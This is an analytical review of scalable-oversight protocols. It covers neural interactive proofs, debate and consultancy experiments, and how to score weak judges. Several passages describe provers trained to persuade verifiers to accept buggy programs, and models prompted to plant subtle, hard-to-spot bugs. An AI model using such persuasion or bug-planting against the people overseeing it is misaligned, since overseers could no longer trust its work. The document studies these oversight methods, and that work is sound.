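Hammond and Adam-Day compare seven protocols. Four are their own, and the others are Anil and colleagues' single-message game (`adp`), debate, and a classifier by Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues (`mac`). In `mac`, a helpful or an unhelpful prover sends the verifier one piece of evidence, and the verifier doesn't know which one sent it.

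| Protocol | Provers | Verifiers | Rounds | Complexity class | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `adp` | 1 | 1 | 2 | NP | No |
| `debate` | 2 | 1 | Any number | PSPACE | No |
| `mac` | 2 | 1 | 2 | MA | No |
| `nip` | 1 | 1 | Any number | PSPACE | No |
| `mnip` | 2 | 1 | Any number | NEXP | No |
| `zk-nip` | 1 | 3 | Any number | PSPACE | Yes |
| `zk-mnip` | 2 | 3 | Any number | NEXP | Yes |

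The complexity class describes how hard a question an ideal verifier could settle with the protocol. NP contains the questions where every "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check, as a completed sudoku grid is. MA also uses a single proof, but the verifier can use randomness to check it and may occasionally make mistakes. PSPACE contains everything a computer can work out with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, such as who wins a board game of limited length with perfect play. A verifier can't read a full proof of that, but it can check one by asking a series of random questions. NEXP contains questions whose proofs may be exponentially long, so the verifier needs two provers whose answers it can check against each other.

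These classes assume a prover with unlimited computing power, a verifier that can run any reasonably fast randomised program, and players who have already found their best strategies. GPT-4o has limited computing power, and nothing guarantees that training will lead GPT-4o mini to the questions a mathematician would design. The classes also describe how difficulty grows as questions get longer, so they don't determine how well a protocol will work on a 50-line program. Debate and `nip` are in the same class, so the column gives no reason to prefer either over the other.

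For `adp`, Anil and colleagues proved that the game's equilibria match valid proof systems, but only for a perfect verifier that makes no random choices and never accepts a false claim. Hammond and Adam-Day show that the result fails without those assumptions. They also say in their ethics statement that their methods lack the strength of the complexity results when the players are machine learning systems.

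The zero-knowledge protocols are meant to let the verifier learn only whether a claim is true. They add a nosy verifier, which tries to extract more from the prover, and a simulator, which tries to write the same conversations without talking to the prover. If the simulator succeeds, the nosy verifier can't have learned anything new from the conversation. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that this could help stop people from copying a model by querying it.

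### Why the worst case

The completeness error is the highest probability that the verifier rejects a true claim with an honest prover's help. The soundness error is the highest probability that any prover can get a false claim accepted. Hammond and Adam-Day call a proof system valid if the two errors add up to less than 1. A verifier that ignores the conversation and accepts 70% of claims at random has a completeness error of 0.3 and a soundness error of 0.7, which add up to 1, so a valid system has to beat random guessing even on the hardest questions.

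Repeating the conversation can make even a weak verifier reliable. Suppose the verifier accepts every true claim at least 70% of the time and every false claim at most 40% of the time. If it runs the conversation 100 times independently and accepts the claim when more than 55 runs end in acceptance, it will be wrong on only about one claim in a thousand.

The same trick fails for a verifier that is good on average but hopeless on a few questions. Compare two verifiers that check programs:

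- Verifier A is always wrong on 1% of programs and always right on the rest.
- Verifier B has a 10% chance of being wrong on every program.

A has a lower average error than B, 1% against 10%. But a majority vote over five independent runs brings B's error below 1%, while A's stays at 1%. A prover that can choose which bugs to plant would also choose from the 1% that A gets wrong. A would look like the better model in ordinary machine learning, which is why Hammond and Adam-Day target the worst case.

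Worst-case validity is closely related to the agent score difference (ASD). A prover under `nip` always argues for acceptance, and the system is valid if the verifier accepts the least convincing true claim more often than the most convincing false one. ASD is an average, so a protocol with a high ASD can still be invalid.

The losses in `nip` come from these definitions. The verifier's loss is the sum of its worst error on true claims and its worst error on false claims. The prover's loss is the first error minus the second, so the prover gains when the verifier accepts claims, whether they are true or false. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the valid proof systems are exactly the approximate equilibria of this game in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover then finds its best response.

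The losses in `adp` are averages, so a common question can dominate them. Hammond and Adam-Day construct a game with four possible questions, one of which comes up so often that the verifier's best policy on average is to optimize for it, even if this leaves the verifier open to deception on the others.

Such an equilibrium is much harder to find than to define. No finite sample is certain to contain the worst program. One suggestion is to use average performance on a sample in place of the worst case. This works if similar questions have similar errors and near-worst questions are common enough, but real tasks may not be so regular. The other suggestion is to add an adversary, a third player that searches for the true and false claims the verifier handles worst. Hammond and Adam-Day concede that optimising for the worst case is intractable in extremely complex real-world settings. In their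 experiments, they use ordinary training and then measure how many hopeless cases remain.

### What a user can change

In *Neural Interactive Proofs Experiments*, the front page of the code repository, Hammond and Adam-Day describe the codebase as easy to extend with new protocols, training algorithms and domains. It is a Python library that logs its runs to Weights & Biases, an online service for tracking experiments.

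A new protocol needs players, channels, a speaking rule and losses. With language models, it also needs prompts that explain each player's role and maximum message length. The formal definition leaves out these details, so two researchers could implement the same messaging game and get different results.

A new domain needs labelled questions, a set of possible messages and models that can read both. The two domains in the paper have almost nothing else in common:

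| | Graph isomorphism | Code validation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Are two networks of nodes the same apart from the names of the nodes? | Does a Python program do what its description asks? |
| Data | 10,000 pairs of graphs | 4,877 problems with two programs each |
| Messages | Nodes | Text of up to 150 words |
| Players | Small neural networks | GPT-4o provers, GPT-4o mini verifiers |
| Training | Reinforcement learning | Expert iteration |

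The training method is a separate choice, so a user can train the same protocol on the same task in two ways and compare the results. This matters a great deal in the code experiment. However, that experiment trains its language models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so repeating it exactly requires OpenAI to keep offering the same models.

### Graph isomorphism

Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the nodes of one turns it into the other. The graphs in this experiment had between 7 and 11 nodes, and half of the pairs were isomorphic.

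The task gives unusually good control over the capability gap. The Weisfeiler-Leman test compares two graphs by labelling each node according to its neighbours' labels and repeating this until a difference appears. Each layer of the networks that Hammond and Adam-Day used can do roughly one round of the test. Of the non-isomorphic pairs, 10% needed one round, 20% needed two and the other 70% needed more. The verifier normally had two layers and the prover had five, so the verifier could recognise at most 30% of the non-isomorphic pairs by itself. If it accepted every pair it couldn't tell apart, it would be right on about 65% of all pairs.

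Hammond and Adam-Day trained both players for 5,000 steps with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and repeated this with ten random seeds. Each player learned separately, without modelling how the other would change. The baseline was the same protocol with a prover that sent random messages.

Under `nip`, the verifier learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. Under `adp`, debate and `mnip`, it didn't improve. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mostly to the task, which has a simple solution for a verifier with one prover. The verifier picks a random node in one graph, and the prover has to point to a matching node in the other. If the graphs are isomorphic, the prover can always do this, and if they aren't, it will sometimes fail. The verifier can't use this test under `adp` because it can't send messages. Under debate and `mnip` it could, but the test is harder to learn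 with two provers.

This ranking differs from what one would expect from the complexity classes. In theory, `mnip` can settle every question that `nip` can, since the verifier could ignore the second prover. Graph isomorphism is in NP, because a full list of matching nodes is a short proof. The `adp` prover could send that list if its messages were long enough, but here each message contained only nodes, far too little for the whole list.

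They also varied the size of the verifier under `nip`. Larger verifiers could solve the task, while the smallest could not. Exchanging messages with a trained prover made the most difference for those in between, which were too weak to solve the task alone but strong enough to learn how to use the prover. For the other protocols, adding layers to the verifier made little difference.

The result also depends on the amount of training data. Accuracy under `nip` rose abruptly when the training set reached 10,000 pairs, so researchers using a smaller set might have concluded that no protocol worked.

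Finally, they tested `zk-nip` by increasing the prover's penalty for giving away extra information. The simulator's conversations tended to get closer to the real ones as the penalty rose, though the relationship was rough.

### Finding planted bugs

The second experiment is much closer to the work people would want to oversee. It uses programming problems from APPS, which come with human-written solutions and tests. For each problem, Hammond and Adam-Day took two solutions and had GPT-4o mini plant a bug in one. They asked the model for an error that was hard to spot and would affect only a small fraction of inputs. They kept a modified program only if it was valid Python and failed at least one test. The median change was seven characters, and in the example they print, the only edit changes a 4 to a 5 in one comparison.

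The method depends on the tests, and Elasky and colleagues later dropped APPS because of wrong labels. One published conversation is about a problem that accepts any password with certain properties. If a test accepts only one of them, a modified program that prints a different valid password would count as faulty.

Under `nip`, a GPT-4o prover tries to persuade a GPT-4o mini verifier to accept a program, whether or not it is correct. The verifier's prompt states this and gives a 50% chance of a subtle bug. The verifier asks questions one at a time, then accepts or rejects the program. This is close to random consultancy, with which GPT-4o mini did much worse than with no help in SOlib's trial. Here the same model benefited, but it had a different task, an explicit warning and training.

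Training used expert iteration. In each of eight rounds, the models played the game on a tenth of the dataset, and each model then trained on the conversations that had earned it a reward. The verifier earned a reward for deciding correctly, and the prover earned one when the verifier accepted the program. Each round of training started again from the original model and used all the rewarded conversations collected so far.

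Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained without a prover. `nip` and `mnip` did best, improving accuracy by "around 11%", which presumably means percentage points. The test set held a tenth of the problems, or just under 1,000 programs, so a difference of this size is unlikely to come from the choice of test questions. Some of the benefit existed before training, since the untrained verifier was also more accurate with a prover than without one, on both easy and hard problems.

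Hammond and Adam-Day measured worst-case performance by running each trained protocol ten times on every test program and counting the programs on which the verifier was wrong all ten times. Under most protocols, the verifier failed on clearly fewer programs by this measure than it did working alone, and it failed on the fewest under `mnip`.

This measure is much weaker than the one in the theory. A verifier that is wrong 80% of the time on a program has only an 11% chance of failing all ten runs, so the measure misses many programs on which the verifier is usually wrong. It also tests the verifier only against the prover that training produced, while soundness requires the verifier to withstand any prover. Adding a selection test like Roger's would make the measure stricter.

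A verifier can also score better on this measure by being less consistent. If two verifiers are both right 70% of the time, and one always gives the same verdict on a given program, that one will fail every time on 30% of programs. If the other has a 70% chance of being right on each program in each run, it will almost never fail ten times in a row. This seems to explain part of the result, because after training the verifier working alone tended to be right every time or wrong every time, while the verifiers that talked to provers remained more varied. That variety is useful if someone runs the protocol repeatedly and takes a vote, but it doesn't make a single verdict more reliable. Always-fail shares are therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy figures.

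### How the training recipe changed the results

Debate did worse than `nip` and `mnip` in this first comparison, mainly because its verifier rejected too many correct programs. The verifier working alone had the same problem.

Expert iteration strengthened the verifier's tendency to reject. Suppose a cautious verifier sees 100 correct programs and 100 faulty ones, and accepts 20 of the correct and 5 of the faulty. It is then trained on the conversations it judged correctly, which are 20 acceptances and 95 rejections. Half of the programs are correct, but 83% of the training examples end in rejection, so the verifier learns that rejecting is usually right.

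Hammond and Adam-Day suspect that debate suffered most because it includes a prover who argues for rejection. That prover only needs to show a bug in one line, while its opponent has to defend every line. In one of their published debates, the verifier asks the defending prover whether any cases might break the program, and that prover names one.

To correct the imbalance, they tried what they call stabilised expert iteration, which splits the verifier's conversations into two groups. In one, they kept only the conversations with correct decisions, as before. In the other, they kept every conversation but replaced the verifier's decision with the true label. The second group's share of the conversations fell steadily from 80% at the start of training to zero by the end. The provers trained as before.

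The new recipe largely stopped the slide towards rejecting everything. The average accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little, with some improving and others getting worse. Every protocol had fewer programs on which the verifier always failed, and debate did particularly well on this measure, so the new recipe also changed how the protocols compared.

The verifier working alone improved most in average accuracy. Hammond and Adam-Day think this is because the new recipe resembles ordinary training on labelled examples. The interactive protocols' accuracy barely changed, so their lead over the unaided verifier must have shrunk. Part of the original gain of about 11 points therefore came from a training method that put the baseline at a disadvantage.

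"Debate" also means something slightly different here than elsewhere. The formal definition has the three players take turns in a single conversation, but in the published transcripts the verifier asks each prover a separate question in every round, and the provers never reply to each other directly. In Khan and colleagues' debates, each debater could attack what the other had written. If debate works because of rebuttal, this version may understate how well it works.

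### A judge that learns

Kenton and colleagues suggested that debate may have helped their judges so little because the models had no training in the protocol. Researchers can test this kind of explanation with the Neural Interactive Proofs codebase, but not with a library like SOlib that only runs fixed models. They can also use the codebase to test whether a weak verifier learns to ask better questions, the skill that the theory of interactive proofs depends on.

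But when the judge is also learning, a difference in scores between protocols may come from a training recipe that suits one protocol better than another, as the trouble with debate shows. Researchers can usually attribute such a difference to the protocol if the judge is fixed. Testing seven protocols properly would mean training each with several recipes, which quickly takes a lot of compute. There is a separate dispute about whether a common framework should fix the judge at all.

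Training also requires correct labels, which are scarce on the tasks that scalable oversight is meant for. Hammond and Adam-Day assume that the verifier has some labelled examples and learns a way of questioning that also works on new ones. Their test problems come from the same dataset as their training problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether a verifier trained on easy programs could oversee much harder ones.

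They list several other limits. The graph experiment didn't use the more advanced methods their theory recommends, such as letting the prover learn faster than the verifier so that the prover can always find its best response. The code experiment used expert iteration instead of full reinforcement learning. The two domains are far from representative of what AI systems now do, and the experiments leave out some important variants, including simultaneous debate and protocols in which the prover chooses its side. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, the slides for their ICLR talk, Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) say that training algorithms still need much progress, and they list larger scale among the things to test next.

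The code provers earned a reward whenever the verifier accepted a program, so their training data included conversations in which they had persuaded it to accept a buggy one. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that models trained to be as persuasive as possible could learn to manipulate people too.

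## Other scores, and whether one number can rank protocols

SOlib ranks protocols by the agent score difference (ASD), and Hammond and Adam-Day count the programs on which a verifier always fails. Few other researchers use either measure. Most report some measure of judge accuracy, but different accuracy measures can rank protocols differently. The study by Elasky and colleagues is useful for comparing these measures because it includes enough detail for readers to recalculate the scores. Julian Michael, who had led the experiments with human debaters on QuALITY, also publicly objected to their choice of score.

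### A critic that is free to agree

In an earlier round of experiments, Elasky and Nakasako let both debaters choose their own positions. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, mainly because judges endorsed plausible arguments when both debaters were wrong.

In the 2026 design, only the proposer writes an answer. The critic, a second copy of the same model, may agree or disagree with it. Both then write two rounds of speeches without changing sides or seeing the other's speech for the same round, and then the judge gives its verdict on the answer. If the proposer correctly says that Mia has 30 pencils left, a good critic agrees, so the judge may read a debate with no disagreement.

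The main baseline is open consultancy. Shorter baselines stop at the proposer's answer or at the critic's opening statement. The answers are the same in every format, so a difference in scores comes from what the judge reads after the answer.

The researchers used five pairs of models, three on code (CodeContests+) and two on logic (ARC-AGI-2), and later added three pairs on olympiad-style maths.

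### Four counts and the scores they produce

In this design, the answer is right or wrong and the judge accepts or rejects it, so each verdict falls into one of four groups. Every score in the table below is calculated from the number of verdicts in each group. The figures are for Gemini 3.1 Pro overseen by Gemini 3 Flash on 120 logic puzzles, and the counts are calculated from the published error rates.

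| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 75) | 74 | 75 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 45) | 22 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 80.8% | 91.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 74.9% | 88.9% |
| Youden's J | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.766 | 0.906 |

A judge can raise its accuracy by leaning towards whichever kind of answer is more common. Here, a judge that accepted every answer would score 62.5%, because the proposer is right that often.

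Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging two rates, the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. Under consultancy these are 98.7% and 51.1%. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%, however good the proposer is.

Youden's J is the first rate plus the second, minus 1. This equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so J always ranks protocols in the same order as balanced accuracy. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, explain why J is useful when comparing models with a judge. If the judge's two rates are the same for both models, the gap between the models' acceptance rates is J times the true gap. For example, if one model is right 70% of the time and another 60%, the gap would be about 5 points with the consultancy judge in the table and about 8 with the debate judge. If a judge only says yes or no, the Brier version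 of the ASD is 2J.

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. The F1 score for right answers is twice the number of right answers the judge accepted, divided by that doubled number plus the judge's total errors. The F1 score for wrong answers is calculated the same way, using the number of wrong answers the judge rejected. For consultancy, the two scores are 148/171 = 0.866 and 46/69 = 0.667, so macro-F1 is 0.766.

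Macro-F1 only partly corrects for an uneven mix of right and wrong answers. If Gemini 3 Flash, as a consultancy judge, kept the same error rates on right and wrong answers but the proposer was right 90% of the time, its macro-F1 would rise from 0.766 to about 0.80 and its accuracy from 81% to 94%. Its balanced accuracy would stay at 75%. Balanced accuracy is therefore better for comparing studies whose agents differ in strength.

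Balanced accuracy is noisy when there are few wrong answers. If an agent got only 29 of 976 code problems wrong, each verdict on one of those 29 would move the score by 1.7 points. Balanced accuracy also gives both kinds of error the same weight, which may not suit the protocol's intended use.

### Results by model pair

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 as their main score. They argued that consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree with the proposer, and that accuracy would reward judges who default to one verdict. The table below gives debate's gain over consultancy, in percentage points, for all eight pairs, with two other scores they published later. The gain in Youden's J is twice the gain in balanced accuracy.

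| Task | Agent / judge | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain in macro-F1 | Gain in accuracy | Gain in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +15.7 | +10.9 | +13.1 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.766 | 0.906 | +14.0 | +10.8 | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.535 | 0.690 | +15.5 | +2.5 | +6.3 |
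| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.682 | 0.746 | +6.4 | +5.0 | +5.8 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.541 | 0.575 | +3.4 | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.4 | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.7 |

Most of debate's benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In the three pairs on code and logic where debate helped, the share of verdicts that accepted a wrong answer fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share that rejected a right one barely changed.

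From the first five pairs, Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge also checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Neither condition held in the two code pairs where debate didn't help. Five pairs are too few to show which condition matters, or whether both just reflect stronger models. The test could also have missed a gain of up to 3 points for gpt-oss and 5 for the weaker Qwen pair.

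The rebuttals had no measurable benefit. On the code and logic pairs where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with or without them 94% to 99% of the time.

### Michael's objection

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal presented these results on an online forum in *When does debate help a weak judge?* Michael commented that macro-F1 could unfairly favour debate because it gives a higher score to a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split, even if the judge is guessing.

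Suppose half the answers are right, and two judges decide without reading anything. One says yes 50% of the time and the other 90%. Both have an accuracy of 50% and a J of 0. For the first judge, both F1 scores are 0.5, so macro-F1 is 0.5. The second judge accepts 90% of the right answers, and half of the answers it accepts are right, so its F1 on right answers is 2 × 0.5 × 0.9/(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.64. It rejects only 10% of the wrong answers, so the other F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.1/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.17. Its macro-F1 is therefore 0.40. (Michael gave 0.18 for this judge, which is close to its F1 on wrong answers alone.)

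So a protocol could gain 10 points of macro-F1 just by getting a judge who can't tell right answers from wrong ones to agree less often. Debate does make judges agree less often, because it adds a speaker who may object. Michael said that earlier experiments avoided the problem by assigning sides. When half the arguments a judge hears are for the wrong answer, plain accuracy already weights the two kinds of error equally.

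Elasky and colleagues replied that their agents choose their own answers, so they can't rely on a 50/50 split. They gave the example of a judge that always agrees with the consultant. On the logic puzzles, where Opus 4.6 was right 60.8% of the time, this judge would also be right 60.8% of the time. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.608/1.608 = 0.756 on right answers and 0 on wrong answers, for a macro-F1 of 0.378. Here macro-F1 shows that the judge is useless better than accuracy does, but balanced accuracy (50%) and J (0) show it more clearly.

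They said this described their own Opus consultancy run, but it doesn't match the error rates in the preprint, which imply that the judge rejected 17 of 119 answers. That gives the macro-F1 of 0.615 in the table above. The arithmetic still holds for a judge that accepts every answer.

The reply also estimated how much of debate's gain comes from this bias. For the stronger Qwen pair on code, the judge accepted 79.0% of answers after a debate and 86.4% after a consultancy. Judges guessing at random with those acceptance rates would have macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, so the bias accounts for about 1 point of the 14-point gain. For the Opus pair, it accounts for about 2 points out of 16. The bias therefore explains little of the gain. Elasky and colleagues conceded that the preprint's dependence on acceptance rates was a problem and promised to add Youden's J.

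### Which conclusions survive a change of score

Debate beat consultancy for the same five pairs under macro-F1, accuracy, balanced accuracy and J. The other three pairs had no gain beyond what chance could explain under any of these scores. Michael's objection therefore doesn't overturn the main finding.

The size of the gains is much less stable. The stronger Qwen pair on maths has the second-largest macro-F1 gain of the eight pairs (15.5 points) but the smallest accuracy gain of the five successful pairs (2.5 points). This is partly because the judge accepted nearly every answer under consultancy. Macro-F1 rises steeply when such a judge catches a few wrong answers, while accuracy moves little because most answers are right. Even so, no mix of errors seems to produce all three of the pair's gains at once, so the researchers probably calculated them on different sets of questions or labels.

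The choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of score. On maths, the gpt-oss judge had a macro-F1 of 0.682 after a consultancy and 0.746 after a debate, but 0.750 when it read only the proposer's answer. So for this pair, debate did not improve on reading the answer alone, and consultancy lowered the judge's score.

The judge's instructions also changed the result. The original prompt for the stronger Qwen pair on code told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own tests. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points of macro-F1. When they kept the original prompt but used the 122B model as the judge, the gain fell to 3.3 points. With both changes it was 1.9 points, which could be chance. Debate's own score stayed between 0.833 and 0.847, so the gain shrank almost entirely because consultancy's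 score rose. Ranking protocols by gain over consultancy would have made debate look much worse.

### Right verdicts for bad reasons

None of the scores above measures whether the judge or critic found the actual error, though finding it is the skill that should carry over to new problems. Scoring this with error labels like those in FindTheFlaws requires a grader who can decide whether the judge's or critic's description of the error matches the label.

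A code debate in the preprint shows how hard that can be. The proposer's program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the correct output was 1. The critic pointed to this input but claimed that the program printed 0, so whether it "identified the error" depends on the grader's rule. The judge then wrongly claimed that the code handled 0 as a special case, and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

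Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the transcripts and mark whether the judge had done its own checking, but they didn't score error identification. Among correct verdicts, the stronger Qwen judge had checked in 98% of debates. The gpt-oss judge had checked in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, although its macro-F1 was nearly the same in both. A measure of the judge's reasoning can therefore show a difference that outcome scores don't show.

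Those rates come from one model reviewer whose labels no person checked, and a judge can write something that looks like checking without doing any. Later figures cast doubt on the 98%. The stronger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong, a wider gap than for gpt-oss or the weaker Qwen pair. The researchers inferred that judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, despite prompts to verify. Some of the gap must come from harder questions, since critics tend to be wrong on those. But if the researchers are right, a better critic would raise every outcome score without the judge learning anything about checking.

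### Elo ratings

Elo ratings score the debaters rather than the judge. Researchers pair debaters against each other, record who wins, and fit a rating to each so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. A debater's rating rises when it persuades the judge, whether or not it is defending the truth, so Elo ratings can't rank protocols by themselves.

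Kenton and colleagues found that judge accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings, though more modestly than in earlier work. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when the agents had trained to win debates, but not when consultants had trained to persuade a judge with no opponent present. Persuasiveness can therefore rise without any gain in accuracy, so a rating needs to be reported with judge accuracy. Ratings also depend on the judge and the pool of opponents, so a score of 1,200 in one tournament can't be compared with a score from another.

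Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, gave the overseer a rating too. They treated oversight as a contest between a "Guard", such as the judge in a debate, and a "Houdini" who tries to get past it. They fitted one rating per model in each role to the win rates between all pairs of models. They then plotted these ratings against the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, as a stand-in for general ability. The slopes show which role gains more from general ability. In debate on TruthfulQA the judges' ratings rose with general ability and the debaters' stayed flat, which is encouraging, although there were only 20 questions per dataset and the debaters were following prompts. The ratings are only relative, because adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. Engels and colleagues also converted them into an estimated chance of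 successfully overseeing a system 400 points stronger, using intermediate models as overseers where that helps. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the three other games. The debate figure is not directly comparable with the others, because a judge who picks sides at random wins 50% of debates, while random players almost never win the other games.

### The case for one headline score

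A benchmark with a single score lets researchers try a change, see whether the score goes up and compare their result with everyone else's. A summary on the site of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes the aim of SOlib as "rapid and competitive evaluation" of protocols. Agreeing on the score beforehand also stops researchers from trying several and reporting the one on which their protocol does best.

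Collot and colleagues make a similar argument about judges. Reporting two rates can leave it unclear which judge is better, since one may accept more right answers while another rejects more wrong ones. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, they used different scores to pick the best of three judges and checked whether that judge also ranked a set of models best. Balanced accuracy picked the right judge 75.2% of the time, macro-F1 70.7%, accuracy 67.5% and F1 61.7%. The simulation drew the judges' rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so many were far worse than any judge a researcher would use.

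A single score can hide the tradeoff between catching violations and raising false alarms. In one of Collot and colleagues' real examples, two judges looked for rule violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke the rules. Judge A caught 63 and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy, and Collot and colleagues call A the correct choice. They are right if the goal is to compare how often models break rules. Someone who must act on every alarm might reasonably prefer B, since A's 16 extra catches come with 64 extra false alarms.

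### When two protocols swap places

Elasky and colleagues' weakest pair on code shows the same problem for oversight protocols. Out of nearly 990 answers, Qwen3-4B rejected about 62 fewer right ones but accepted about 35 more wrong ones after a debate than after reading only the answer. Debate scores 2.7 points higher on accuracy and 1 point higher on macro-F1, but reading only the answer scores higher on balanced accuracy, by less than half a point. Reading only the answer is the better protocol if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

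Elasky and colleagues argue that rewarding a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. By their standard, the debate format probably made this judge worse.

The ranking can also depend on how often the agent is right. Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, where one debater argues for the answer it believes and the other opposes it. Judges were slightly less accurate with debate when the agent was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. If the agent were nearly always right, consultancy would therefore have the higher average accuracy, even though debate is better at catching the agent's mistakes.

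Averages hide another kind of reversal. Suppose two protocols are each run on the same 100 right and 100 wrong answers. Of the wrong answers, 80 contain arithmetic slips and 20 come from misreading the problem, like the answer 42 to the problem about Mia's pencils.

| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 100) | 95 | 90 |
| Arithmetic slips accepted (of 80) | 4 | 20 |
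| Misreadings accepted (of 20) | 16 | 5 |
| Accuracy and balanced accuracy | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Youden's J | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Youden's J if every wrong answer is a misreading | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Protocol A does better on every average score, but it accepts 80% of misreadings, while protocol B accepts 25% of wrong answers, whether or not they are misreadings. The two perform equally well when a third of the wrong answers are misreadings, and B is better when the share is higher. An agent that learns from the judge's verdicts under protocol A has an incentive to produce more misreadings, because they are rewarded almost as often as right answers.

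Worst-case figures have problems too, because they depend on how the experimenter sorts the errors into groups, and those groups are often small. An acceptance rate of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 60% to above 90%. If protocols were ranked by their worst group, the top protocols would mostly be ones that got lucky on a handful of questions.

Balanced accuracy therefore seems the best headline number for judges that give yes-or-no verdicts, as long as it is reported with the two rates behind it and the acceptance rate for each recognisable kind of error. Checking the judge's reasoning on a sample would cover what the counts can't. Researchers need only publish the four counts for each protocol to let readers compute accuracy, balanced accuracy, J and macro-F1, and decide for themselves how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.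 Probability-based scores like the ASD also need the judge's stated probabilities for each question.

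## What a shared framework should fix: the judge, the agent's side and the budget

Readers who have the four counts for a protocol can calculate a new score, but they can't change the judge, the agent's side or the length of the speeches. Researchers make those choices before the experiment starts, and five of the most detailed frameworks differ on them.

| Framework | Judge | Who picks the agent's side | Turns and length | Training |
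|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Four models of different strength | The experimenter, who runs both sides; "open" results come from the same runs | Three rounds by default | None |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues (SOlib) | The user's choice; GPT-4o mini in the published run | The experimenter, who runs both sides | The user's choice; 2 or 4 turns in the published run, with a word limit | None |
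| Hammond and Adam-Day | Learns within the protocol | The protocol; a lone prover always argues for acceptance | The protocol's message rules; up to 150 words a message on code | Judge and agents |
| Elasky and colleagues | A weaker model from the agent's own family | The proposer writes its own answer; the critic agrees or disagrees | Two rounds of speeches after the openings | None |
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4o mini or Gemma 3 4B, with GPT-4 as a check | Each consultant starts from its own answer | Up to five turns; 150 words an argument in debate | None |

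### A common judge or the protocol's own

The main reason to fix the judge is that if two groups use the same weak model with the same prompt, a difference between their scores can't come from the judge. An open model suits the role best because anyone can keep a copy, while a company can withdraw a model it hosts.

Kenton and colleagues included the open model Gemma 7B partly to help others reproduce their work, but it was the least useful of their four judges. It was no more accurate with debate than without help on either type of task they gave it. They concluded it was probably too weak to learn much from the protocols.

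The effect of debate also varied among the other judges. On the closed tasks, where agent and judge see the same question, GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone (p = 0.037). For Gemini Pro 1.0 the difference was not significant (p = 0.1), and Gemini Pro 1.5, which also played the debaters, did worse with debate. A benchmark that used only one of these judges could have found that debate helps, harms or makes no significant difference, depending on the judge.

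The choice of judge can also change which of two protocols wins. Jiang and colleagues, using GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the consultants, found that disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judge for each dataset. With the two stronger judges, debate won by 3.7 and 2.8 points.

A fixed judge may also favour some agents over others, since judges seem to prefer debaters similar to themselves. Elasky and colleagues always paired the critic with a judge from the same model family, such as Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5. A reader of their post suggested that this might help the judge follow the critic, or might make both miss the same errors. Elasky and colleagues thought the second was more likely and planned to test pairs from different families.

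One reason to leave the judge to the protocol's designers is that standard training may put debate at a disadvantage. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the usual fine-tuning favours the judge-alone baseline, because users and benchmarks mostly ask models direct questions, so models are less used to judging debates. If they are right, tests with an off-the-shelf judge underestimate debate, and a little training could correct this. They suggest fine-tuning judges on debates.

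Prompts raise the same problem. Kenton and colleagues had judges reason step by step before answering, which mostly lowered accuracy or made no difference. They guess that the weaker judges then ignored the debaters' better reasoning in favour of their own. Elasky and colleagues, working with newer models, however, coached judges to try the problem themselves before using the proposer's answer. They wrote separate prompts for each setting but limited revisions to avoid overfitting. A common prompt would have to follow one of these approaches.

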